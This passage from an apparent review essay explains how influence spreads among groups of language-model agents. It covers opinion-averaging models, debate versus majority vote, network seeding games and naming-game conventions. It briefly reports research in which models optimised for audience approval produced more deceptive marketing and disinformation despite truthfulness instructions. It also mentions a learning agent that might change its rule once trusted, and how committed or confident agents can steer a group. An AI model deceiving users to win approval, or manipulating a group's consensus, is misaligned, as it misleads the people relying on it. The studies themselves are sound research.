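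In the courtroom example, competition helps the judge. Even though she reasons perfectly, she gains nothing from a single lawyer, because the lawyer can group guilty and innocent defendants together. To gain, she needs a rival lawyer who loses from this grouping and can undo it.

A rival sender's ability to protect the receiver depends on what the senders control. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), they can send only truthful reports and choose only when to send them. A sender with a stake in the receiver's estimate can still persuade by timing alone, and the opposing sender has to decide when it is worth intervening. A rival that can't reveal everything at once therefore doesn't necessarily protect the receiver.

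Real receivers probably fall between the two models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had language models argue opposite sides of legal disputes before other language models acting as judges. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Stronger advocates may well find better legal points. But every judge's verdicts depended partly on which model argued which side, which wouldn't happen if the judge fully understood each case.

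Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they make strong assumptions about the user, who must form correct beliefs and use every adviser optimally. They also assume that the advisers find an equilibrium of a very complicated game and then stick to their rules. Fixed weights make this commitment plausible today, but an agent that keeps learning after its release could change its rule once the user trusts it. The guarantee does not cover that case.

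The advisers' motives may be the weakest point. A company usually wants its model to be chosen, and users may choose a model for its appeal rather than its accuracy. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The simulated audiences rewarded messages they liked, whereas the user in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* chooses an adviser by how well her decisions turn out. Competition is more likely to work in users' favour where they can check those outcomes, as a doctor can when she sees whether her patients recover.

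## Group discussion as weighted averaging of opinions

A receiver that averages rival influencers' messages hears them once and doesn't reply, but in a group discussion every agent both sends and receives messages, usually over several rounds. Developers often have several language models discuss a question this way, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. The influencer in such a group is the agent whose initial opinion has the most weight in the final one, whether or not it tries to persuade anyone.

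### Averaging until everyone agrees

Morris DeGroot published the simplest model of group discussion in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the agents it listens to. The weights stay the same from round to round.

Suppose two agents estimate the probability that a statement is true, starting at 0.9 and 0.3. Agent 1 puts a weight of 0.7 on its own opinion and 0.3 on agent 2's. Agent 2 puts 0.4 on its own and 0.6 on agent 1's. After one round they are at 0.72 and 0.66, after two rounds at 0.702 and 0.696, and they keep approaching 0.7. This limit is two thirds of 0.9 plus one third of 0.3. Agent 1's initial opinion counts twice as much as agent 2's because agent 2 gives agent 1 twice the weight that agent 1 gives agent 2.

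A larger group also reaches consensus if every agent influences every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent keeps some weight on its own opinion. If no agent does, opinions may never settle, as when two agents listen only to each other and keep swapping opinions.

### Agents that hold on to their first opinion

Real discussions often end in disagreement. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model with a permanent pull towards the opinion each agent started with. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, apply the extended model to language models. An agent's belief is then a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, and agent i updates it like this:

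bᵢ(t + 1) = gᵢsᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)mᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − gᵢ)(1 − mᵢ)[wᵢ₁b₁(t) + … + wᵢₙbₙ(t)]

- **Initial belief:** sᵢ is what the agent believed before the discussion. Its weight gᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's stubbornness.
- **Current belief:** bᵢ(t) is what the agent believes now, and mᵢ is the share of the remaining weight that it keeps on this.
- **Peers:** the bracket is a weighted average of the other agents' current beliefs. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1.

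An agent with a high mᵢ changes its belief slowly but can still end up far from its initial belief. A stubborn agent may move quickly, but its initial belief keeps pulling it back. If no agent is stubborn, the model is DeGroot's.

To find out where the discussion ends, collect the weights on current beliefs in a matrix H, with agent i's weight on agent j's current belief in row i and column j. Beliefs converge if the spectral radius of H is below 1, which means that multiplying by H again and again shrinks any list of numbers to zero. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives a simple case in which this holds: at least one agent is stubborn, and every agent influences every other, directly or through intermediaries. The final beliefs are then

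B* = (I − H)⁻¹GS

where I is the identity matrix, G has the agents' stubbornness on its diagonal and S contains their initial beliefs. Each final belief is a weighted average of the initial ones. Bause and colleagues call B* an equilibrium, but it is only a resting point, not a Nash equilibrium, because the agents in this model have no payoffs.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 listen only to each other (so both m's are 0) and have stubbornness 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Agent 1 starts out certain that a statement is true, and agent 2 starts out certain that it is false.

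| Round | Agent 1's belief | Agent 2's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.928 | 0.768 |
| Resting point | 0.952 | 0.762 |

When the beliefs stop changing, b₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.2b₂ and b₂ = 0.2s₂ + 0.8b₁. Solving these gives b₁ = 0.952s₁ + 0.048s₂ and b₂ = 0.762s₁ + 0.238s₂. Agent 1's initial belief therefore has a weight of about 86% in the average final belief. The agents agree after one round, but then diverge again because each keeps giving weight to its own initial belief.

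### Five language models discuss a question

Bause and colleagues had five copies of the same language model discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with each agent seeing all the others' responses. They ran these discussions with GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. They used 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, 300 from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 100 from CommonsenseQA. In some runs all five agents had the same instructions, and in others they had different roles (such as doctor or careless student), communication styles or fields of expertise.

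The fitted model reproduced the agents' beliefs with a mean squared error of about 0.002, so it was typically off by roughly 4 percentage points. The fit is close, but the model is also flexible, with 25 free parameters for each five-agent discussion. On BBQ, where each question has three options, five rounds of beliefs contain only about 50 independent numbers to fit.

The fitted parameters, and therefore the weight of each agent's initial view, differed a lot from question to question. Machine-learning researchers call a system like this a mixture of experts. It combines several predictors with a router that sets the weight of each one for a given input. Here the router emerges from the discussion without being trained.

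If the router works, a discussion should beat any fixed set of weights. Bause and colleagues compared the group's answers with two alternatives that need no discussion. One averages the initial beliefs and picks the most probable answer. The other uses a single set of model parameters for all questions, chosen to predict the correct answers as well as possible. These are the accuracies, averaged over the three models and four kinds of instructions:

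| | Average of initial beliefs | Fixed parameters | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2% | 71.0% | 72.3% |
| BBQ | 88.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.0% | 77.6% | 77.1% |

Discussion did better only on MMLU-Pro, where it beat the plain average in all twelve combinations of model and instructions. On CommonsenseQA, the fixed parameters did at least as well in eleven of the twelve. So although the weights change with the question, this doesn't always help.

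### When a group beats its best member

Bause and colleagues derive a condition under which a group does better than its best member. They measure error by the Brier loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability an agent gives each answer and the truth (1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others).

Take a chemist and a lawyer who answer questions with two options, half of them about chemistry and half about law. Each gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in their own subject, for a loss of 0.02, and 0.5 in the other subject, for a loss of 0.5. Either of them alone has an average loss of 0.26. The group's result depends on three quantities:

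- **Specialisation gain** is how much better the best agent for each question does than the best agent overall. Here it is 0.26 − 0.02 = 0.24.
- **Diversity** is the average squared distance between the members' beliefs and the group's belief, using the group's weights. It measures how much error averaging removes.
- **Routing regret** is the extra loss from giving weight to anyone other than the best agent for the question.

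The group beats its best member if specialisation gain plus diversity exceeds routing regret.

| Weight on the right specialist | Gain | Diversity | Regret | Group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the group does worse than either member would alone.

The condition is exact whenever the group's belief is a weighted average of the initial beliefs, so checking it on individual questions, as Bause and colleagues did, is mostly another test of how well the averaging model fits. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the condition usually held and the group usually won. With Qwen2.5-72B, the group lost more often, mostly on questions where the condition failed. Nobody can use the condition to decide in advance whether to hold a discussion, because calculating the regret requires the correct answers.

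During the discussion, the agents don't know who is right either, but they may notice who is confident. Bause and colleagues define confidence as 1 if an agent puts all its probability on one answer and 0 if it considers all answers equally likely. In the example, the specialist has a confidence of 0.53 and the other agent has 0, so following the more confident agent always works.

This depends on calibration, meaning that agents are more confident when they are more likely to be right. Suppose that, outside their own subject, the chemist and the lawyer each give a probability of 0.95 to the wrong answer. The more confident agent on each question is then wrong, and a group that follows that agent has a loss of about 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. Either agent alone would average 0.91, and weighting both equally would reduce the loss to 0.55. Diversity doesn't help the group that follows confidence,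 because that group gives all its weight to one agent.

Occasionally picking the wrong agent to follow is less serious. With the original, well-calibrated specialists, following one agent still works better than weighting all agents equally, as long as the group picks the wrong agent less than a third of the time.

### Who becomes the influencer

To find out what makes an agent influential, Bause and colleagues calculated the weight of each agent's initial view at the resting point. They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict influence from the agents' confidence, their competence and how far they agreed with the group at the start. On discussions not used in training, the predictions had an R² of 0.7, which means that they accounted for about 70% of the variation in influence. A second set of forests predicted whether an agent would be the group's most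 influential member, with an accuracy of 0.9. (Since only one agent in five can be the most influential, always answering "no" would already be right 80% of the time.)

Confidence was among the strongest predictors of an agent's influence, and confidence relative to the other agents mattered more than absolute confidence. An agent that is 80% sure may dominate a hesitant group, but not a group in which another agent is 99% sure. In one discussion, the most confident agent convinced a majority to change their answers. Confident agents were also less likely to change their own answers, even when they disagreed with the majority.

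More competent agents tended to have more influence, but influence was more strongly related to stubbornness than to competence. An agent's assigned role also affected its influence. This suggests that agents respond both to how sure a peer is and to how confident it sounds.

These are correlations, and harder questions may affect both confidence and influence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) changed the messages, using three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. When they removed either the peer's answer or its reasoning, they found that the reasoning accounted for more of the influence, 69% on one model. Describing the peer's track record as strong instead of poor moved an agent that was evenly split between two answers to between 64% and 87% for the peer's answer, depending on the model. Describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary member of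 the public moved it to between 50% and 69%. A peer described as a professor with a poor track record had less influence than a peer with no description.

So these models don't simply defer to authority. Evidence about reliability has more effect, at least if someone states it. In an ordinary discussion nobody does, and confidence may be the best substitute available. (Model size can also give an agent influence.)

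### How stubborn agents can still agree

Bause and colleagues found that the groups in their experiments usually reached consensus. They call this unexpected because consensus in the Friedkin-Johnsen model requires special conditions, such as little or no stubbornness. Yet they also found that the most stubborn agents were the most influential.

The two findings are compatible because consensus depends on the agents' absolute stubbornness, while influence depends on their relative stubbornness. For two agents that listen only to each other, the final gap between their beliefs is the initial gap multiplied by g₁g₂/(g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂). With stubbornness 0.8 and 0.2, 19% of the initial disagreement remains. If both values are ten times smaller, less than 2% remains, but agent 1's initial view still has a weight of 80%. If only one agent is stubborn, everyone ends up at that agent's initial view,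 so a group with one firm member and four open-minded ones will reach consensus and have an obvious influencer.

The formula itself also creates part of the link between stubbornness and influence. The expression (I − H)⁻¹GS multiplies each agent's initial belief by its stubbornness, so an agent with no stubbornness has no influence, however persuasive its arguments.

Five rounds may also be too few to reach the resting point. Suppose two agents with stubbornness 0.08 and 0.02 divide the rest of their weight equally between their own current belief and the other's. After five rounds, the gap between their beliefs is only 5% of its initial size, which looks like consensus. But the more stubborn agent's initial view then has a weight of only 57%, while the resting-point formula gives 80%. So when stubbornness is low, the formula can exaggerate an agent's influence on the group's actual answer.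 Bause and colleagues excluded about 4% of the fitted discussions from their influence analysis because the formula was numerically unstable for them.

### Beliefs that averaging can't explain

An average lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so in a Friedkin-Johnsen discussion no agent can become more confident in an answer than the most confident agent was at the start. But people who discover that they have independent evidence for the same conclusion often become more confident than any of them was before, and language models can too.

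In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. In one discussion among copies of Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate. In 77% of this model's discussions, the probability of the correct disease at some point exceeded the highest initial estimate by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, this happened in about a quarter of discussions.

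They explain this with a hidden "anchor", a belief that pulls on an agent throughout the discussion but may differ from the agent's first answer. For Llama, a model with anchors predicted changes of belief in new discussions fairly well (R² of 0.44), while the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models explained almost nothing (about 0.05). Adding anchors didn't improve predictions on average for Qwen and made them much worse for gpt-oss. Llama's rising confidence didn't make it more accurate. Its groups ended up favouring the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% each for Qwen and gpt-oss.

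Bause and colleagues found a good fit, but these results make it less impressive. They scored the model on how well it predicted beliefs, which a model can do well just because most beliefs barely change between rounds. Pokharel and Dantu scored it on how well it predicted the changes in belief.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) also found a pull towards something other than the initial opinion. They assigned opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control to networks of 30 agents and let them exchange posts. Adding stubbornness to DeGroot's model barely improved its predictions, but adding a pull towards one opinion shared by all the agents reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The agents drifted towards this shared opinion even though their instructions repeated their assigned opinions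 throughout.

Two differences in design may explain why stubbornness matters so much more in Bause and colleagues' experiments than in Probine and colleagues'. Bause and colleagues' agents started from their own answers, which are probably close to the view the model tends toward. Bause and colleagues also fitted a separate stubbornness value for each agent, whereas Probine and colleagues used one value for the whole group, which can't represent a single stubborn agent among flexible ones.

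### Debate against a simple vote

An alternative to discussion is to ask several agents separately and take the most common answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, with five agents. The table shows average accuracy for each model, using the form of debate that did best on average for that model.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
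| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's advantage comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the two score almost the same. For Llama, voting is still about two points ahead when arithmetic is excluded.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which agents treat one another's answers as evidence. Suppose each agent's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. After reading five answers, the agent adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five answers are right, so six of the ten balls are now for the right answer, which is still 60%. A particular discussion may raise or lower the belief, but the expected belief never changes,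 which makes the process a martingale. A majority vote, by contrast, amplifies a small advantage. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time.

DeGroot averaging also leaves the group's average belief where it started when all agents have equal influence. Discussion can improve that average only if the better-informed agents get more weight, which Bause and colleagues' router may achieve. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) makes a similar point about two conflicting theories. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate converges to the truth if it starts from a correct seed, while Choi and colleagues' result assumes that information flows equally among similar agents, a symmetry that appointing a leader breaks.

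Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could improve with better weighting. When they made agents keep any correct answer they had given, which requires an answer key, Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Without an answer key, they had agents favour the previous round's majority answer. With this change, the best version of debate reached 76.3%, still slightly below a plain vote.

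More recent tests show slightly better results for debate. Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of debate among three agents beat the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points on two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 on the third. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering their answers alone for the same number of rounds, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

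This makes agreement after a debate weak evidence. Batra and colleagues measured the correlation ρ between the agents' successes and failures, and calculated that three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where they had initially disagreed, the three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for agents that reflected alone. The averaging model explains this result, because once every agent holds the same mixture of initial beliefs, a second agent's answer adds no information.

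The best method probably depends on the agents. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that voting worked significantly better for models with 8 billion parameters, while negotiating a shared conclusion generally worked better for models with 30 billion or more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of three identical Claude Sonnet 4 judges did worst when they had to reach consensus, but deliberation was useful when the panels were diverse. Diversity also seemed to help in one of Choi and colleagues' tests. With roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored up to 84% on medical questions and voting scored 82%. But on school mathematics, debate among agents with different roles still scored well below voting.

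A vote is therefore a sensible default for similar agents, and it takes less computation than discussion. Discussion helps more when agents know different things and can tell who knows what.

### Rivals that seed a network

Outsiders can also influence a group before its discussion begins. *Scalable Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Agent Influence Games on Networks* (Christia, Curry and colleagues, 2021) studies rivals, such as brands or political parties, that each have a budget for changing people's initial opinions. These rivals compete by choosing whom to spend it on, rather than by exaggerating, as rivals that send messages to an averaging receiver do.

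Each person's initial belief consists of shares, one for each rival, that add up to 1. If a rival has share s and spends x on that person, its share becomes (s + x)/(1 + T), where T is the rivals' total spending on that person. People then average their beliefs as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with the new shares as their initial beliefs, and each rival's payoff depends on the beliefs people settle on.

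Christia and colleagues assume that the payoffs always add up to the same total, that more support never hurts a rival, and that payoffs are convex, meaning that each extra bit of support is worth at least as much to a rival as the last. They prove that the game then has a pure Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is unique if payoffs are also continuous and always rise with support, and if everyone starts with some belief in every rival.

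Only linear payoffs, such as a rival's average share of belief, satisfy the assumptions. With two rivals, one payoff is a constant minus the other, so if both are convex, both are also concave and therefore linear. The same argument works for more rivals, by considering cases where all but two have no support.

With linear payoffs, no rival needs to randomise, because spending on a person has diminishing returns. If a rival starts with a share of 0.5 and nobody else spends anything, its first unit of spending raises the share to 0.75 and its second raises it only to 0.83. Spending the average of two plans is therefore always at least as good as choosing between them at random.

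Suppose two rivals compete to sway the average final belief of agent 1, with stubbornness 0.8, and agent 2, with stubbornness 0.2. Each agent starts out divided equally between the rivals, and each rival has a budget of 1. Agent 1's initial view counts six times as much as agent 2's in that average, so in the only equilibrium both rivals spend everything on agent 1. They would start spending on agent 2 only if their budgets exceeded 2.5. Their spending cancels out, so the average stays evenly divided, but if one rival stopped spending, the average would shift toward the other.

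For linear payoffs, Christia and colleagues show that a computer can find an equilibrium in time that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the network. Rivals can also learn an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. If each does as well in the long run as it would have done with the best fixed plan, their average spending converges to a pure equilibrium. In simulations with two rivals on random networks of up to 10,000 people, the calculation converged quickly on a laptop. Spending depended partly on the structure of the network and people's initial opinions.

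The rivals in this game know exactly how much weight each person gives to everyone else's opinion, but in Bause and colleagues' discussions, those weights changed with the question. Someone trying to seed an opinion in a group of language models would have to guess which agent would be most influential, and the agents' relative confidence would be a good clue.

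## Which model's convention a mixed population adopts

In a discussion, agents can take a peer's confidence as a sign that it is right. But agents often have to agree on something that has no right answer, such as a file format or the side of a corridor on which robots pass. A shared choice between equally good options is called a convention. When different language models have to settle on a convention, knowledge and arguments can't decide between the options. The model that influences the others is the one whose initial choice they all end up adopting.

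### The naming game

Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995, and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues analysed a minimal version in 2006. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues summarise the rules in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). Every agent keeps a list of names for the same object, and all lists start empty. At each step, a random speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and passes it to a random listener. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its list.

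The lists grow at first because different pairs invent different words. Then the lists begin to overlap, exchanges succeed more often, and one word quickly takes over. No agent sees the whole population or aims for general agreement. The number of steps needed for agreement grows roughly as N^1.5 for N agents, so four times as many agents need about eight times as many steps.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a version of this game. In each interaction, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a population. The researchers tested four models in separate populations, and all of them formed conventions. Three did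 so within 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents.

The letters were equally good, yet some won far more often than others. In some cases the model preferred a letter from the start, but a preference could also arise during the game. When the only letters were Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. All 40 populations nevertheless ended up with M because of how the agents reacted to their memories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Tests of a single agent without memories would miss this preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can override a model's own preference, and that the result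 depends on group size.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a coordination game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models, when asked, described the game as having only two players. If each pair had stuck to its first successful letter, as makes sense in a two-player game, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. The models may well have recognised that matching is rewarded, but the prompt stated this anyway, and it doesn't explain why the population settles on one letter rather than another.

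### Committed minorities

A committed minority is a group of agents that always choose the same option, whatever the others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on Q or M and then introduced agents committed to the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest. The strong convention is the letter that a population of that model usually settles on by itself.

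| Model | Population | Needed against the weak convention | Needed against the strong convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 11 | 16 |

In theoretical models, the threshold is between 10% and 40% of the population, and Damon Centola and colleagues found about 25% in an experiment with people. For the language models, it ranged from 0% to 67%, so it sometimes required a majority. Llama-3.1 populations abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the model and on which convention it already favours.

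The outcome also depends on where the committed agents sit in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using response probabilities extracted from four language models. In a network where a few agents, called hubs, have many more contacts than the rest, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

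The network's structure occasionally changed which convention the agents adopted. GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but they settled on "he" 95% of the time when each agent had only four contacts.

The effect of committed agents can last after they leave. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied groups of 50 agents that chose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's. Adding 35 committed agents moved one group from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group stayed there after they left. On energy, even 225 committed agents moved a group away from renewables only while they were present. The shift lasts only if the agents' tendency to follow the majority is strong enough to outweigh their own preference.

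### Larger and smaller models in one population

Committed agents follow a script. Without them, copies of one model that have no preference settle on a convention by luck. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains that an agent's arbitrary early choice enters another agent's memory, makes that agent more likely to repeat it, and can spread from there. Luck matters less in large populations, where random choices average out and weak preferences decide the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", either could win among 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently among 800.

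Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, asked which model's convention a population adopts when its agents run on different models. Their standard population has 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model starts with its own label, a meaningless five-letter string such as "fmhja". Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it heard, and at the start all 20 are its own model's label. In each interaction, a random speaker names a label, and a random listener adds it to its memory and drops the oldest one. Agents earn no points, and the prompt mentions neither a reward nor a goal of agreement.

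The experiment included 108 trials for each of seven model families: Anthropic's Claude 5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. The labels rotated among the models so that a preference for a particular string would not favour one model. In every family, the large model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. For the commercial families, "large" means more capable, and the three Gemini models are successive generations. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, won 78% of its trials, compared with 33% expected by chance.

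In typical trials, the memories of all the agents, including the large model's, first moved towards an even mixture of the labels. One label took over only after that, so the agents whose label won had not simply resisted change.

In a simpler contest with two labels and six-slot memories, 12 agents of a larger model met 12 of a smaller one:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Trials won by the larger model |
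|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 of 48 (81%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 40 of 48 (83%) |

Longer memories generally helped the larger model in the open-weight families. With 20 memory slots, Gemma 4 31B won 90% of its trials against E4B. GPT-5 did not benefit from longer memories and won 62%.

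Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of the trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%, all fairly close to chance. They conclude that a model needs a substantial advantage in size, or capability, to become the influencer. But general ability alone doesn't explain influence in this game, because these models differ in capability despite their similar sizes. On MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks they use to rank models, Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69.0%. That gap is as wide as the one between Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 E4B, yet Gemma 4 31B won only slightly more trials than Qwen 2.5 32B.

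### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain their results by how agents use their memories. Suppose 60% of an agent's memory is one label and 40% is another. The agent might name the majority label 60% of the time, or it might name it more often than that. A model's assertion strength, w, measures how strongly it favours the majority. If label k has a share mₖ of an agent's memory, the agent names it with probability

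xₖ = mₖ[1 + w(mₖ − M)]

where M is the sum of the squares of all the shares. An agent with w = 0 names each label exactly as often as it appears in its memory. The estimates for Gemma 4 are 3.44 for the 31B model, 3.19 for the 26B model and 2.52 for E4B. With a memory split 60 to 40, the 31B model therefore names the majority label 77% of the time and E4B names it 72% of the time.

This small difference can shift a population toward one model's label. Suppose that, early in a game, every agent's memory consists of 60% its own model's label and 20% each of the other two, so that each label fills a third of all memories. According to the formula, the 31B agents name their own label 93% of the time, the 26B agents 91% and the E4B agents 84%. Listeners therefore hear the 31B model's label 35.2% of the time, the 26B model's 34.0% and E4B's 30.8%. As listeners store what they hear, the 31B label's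 share of all memories grows.

For the population as a whole, Minegishi and colleagues define an energy function, borrowing an idea from physics:

E = −½(w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₃²)

Here xₖ is label k's share of everything the agents say, and wₖ is the assertion strength of the model that introduced the label. The function has a well at each possible consensus, and the well for label k has a depth of wₖ/2. The Gemma 4 wells are at −1.72, −1.59 and −1.26, while a population with equal shares starts at −0.51. If all strengths were equal, the wells would be equally deep and chance would determine which label won, as in Tanaka's lottery.

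The population is supposed to move downhill according to the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how successful types spread:

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ(wₖxₖ − F), where F = w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₃²

The product wₖxₖ is the label's weighted share, and F is the average weighted share, with each label counted in proportion to how often agents name it. A label spreads if its weighted share is above this average. Time τ is measured in memory lifetimes. One lifetime is 20 rounds, about how long an agent takes to replace everything in its memory.

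With equal shares of 1/3, F is 1.017 for the Gemma 4 models, and the equation gives these rates:

| Label brought by | Strength | Weighted share | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.44 | 1.147 | ⅓ × (1.147 − 1.017) = +0.043 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.19 | 1.063 | ⅓ × (1.063 − 1.017) = +0.016 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.52 | 0.840 | ⅓ × (0.840 − 1.017) = −0.059 |

If these rates held for one memory lifetime, the shares would change from 33.3% each to 37.7%, 34.9% and 27.4%. Recalculating with these shares gives rates of +0.086, +0.016 and −0.103. The 31B model's label now grows twice as fast as before, because it has both the greatest strength and the greatest share. After another step, the 26B model's label starts to shrink as well.

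From equal shares, the equation always leads to the 31B model's label. The real populations reached it in only 78% of trials, because each interaction is a random draw and a chance run of early draws can lead a population to settle on another label.

### Problems with the explanation

In the three open-weight families, larger models have greater assertion strength, and in all nine same-family pairs, the model with greater assertion strength has the higher win rate. But Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same runs they use them to explain. They acknowledge that the match is a check of consistency and does not predict new results.

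They also compared the change in shares that the equation predicts for each round with the actual change. The correlation was 0.65 for Gemma 4, 0.55 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.57 for Qwen 2.5, so the equation accounts for 30% to 42% of the variation. That is reasonable for such a noisy process, but it is weak evidence about which model's convention the population adopts, because any equation in which common labels become more common would predict some of the change correctly.

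A deeper problem is that the energy function assigns strength to labels, when strength is a property of agents. Once the 31B agents' memories contain mostly E4B's label, the agents amplify it as strongly as they would their own. Small models won 7% to 9% of the trials in these families, and in those trials the energy often rose when it should have fallen. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version in which each agent's strength acts on whatever the agent currently says. It matched the round-by-round changes about as well (0.65 to 0.66) and handled the small models' wins better. But its wells are all equally deep, so it no longer predicts a winner.

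The larger model's advantage therefore probably matters early on, while the models' memories still differ, as in the example with 60% and 20%, and fades as they become alike. The original equation leaves this out, which leads to odd predictions for unequal numbers. Qwen 3.5 122B has a strength of 2.91 and the 9B model has 0.22. With only these two models, the equation predicts that the larger one's label will win whenever its share exceeds 0.22/(2.91 + 0.22), or 7%. Two large agents should then convert 22 small ones, even though the two would soon have memories full of the small model's label. Minegishi and colleagues tested only equal numbers of each model.

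The formula for a single agent can also give probabilities above 100%. If 90% of a memory is one label, a strength of 3.44 gives 115%. The estimated strengths are therefore best read as rough measures of how agents treat mixed memories.

Assertion strength also does not explain the results in every family. In the commercial families, the same estimate did not separate the large models from the medium ones, although the large models won more often. Comparisons across families are also puzzling, because Gemma 4 E4B has a higher strength than Qwen 3.5 35B (1.55), which has far more parameters.

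Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that larger models follow the majority more strongly because they are better at in-context learning, or picking up patterns from examples in a prompt. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) provides some independent support. It found that more capable models can reach agreement in much larger groups, and that this depends on how strongly agents follow the majority. But Minegishi and colleagues did not measure in-context learning separately. Larger models may instead be better at guessing the purpose of the game, since they can read in the prompt that both players are choosing a label for the same thing.

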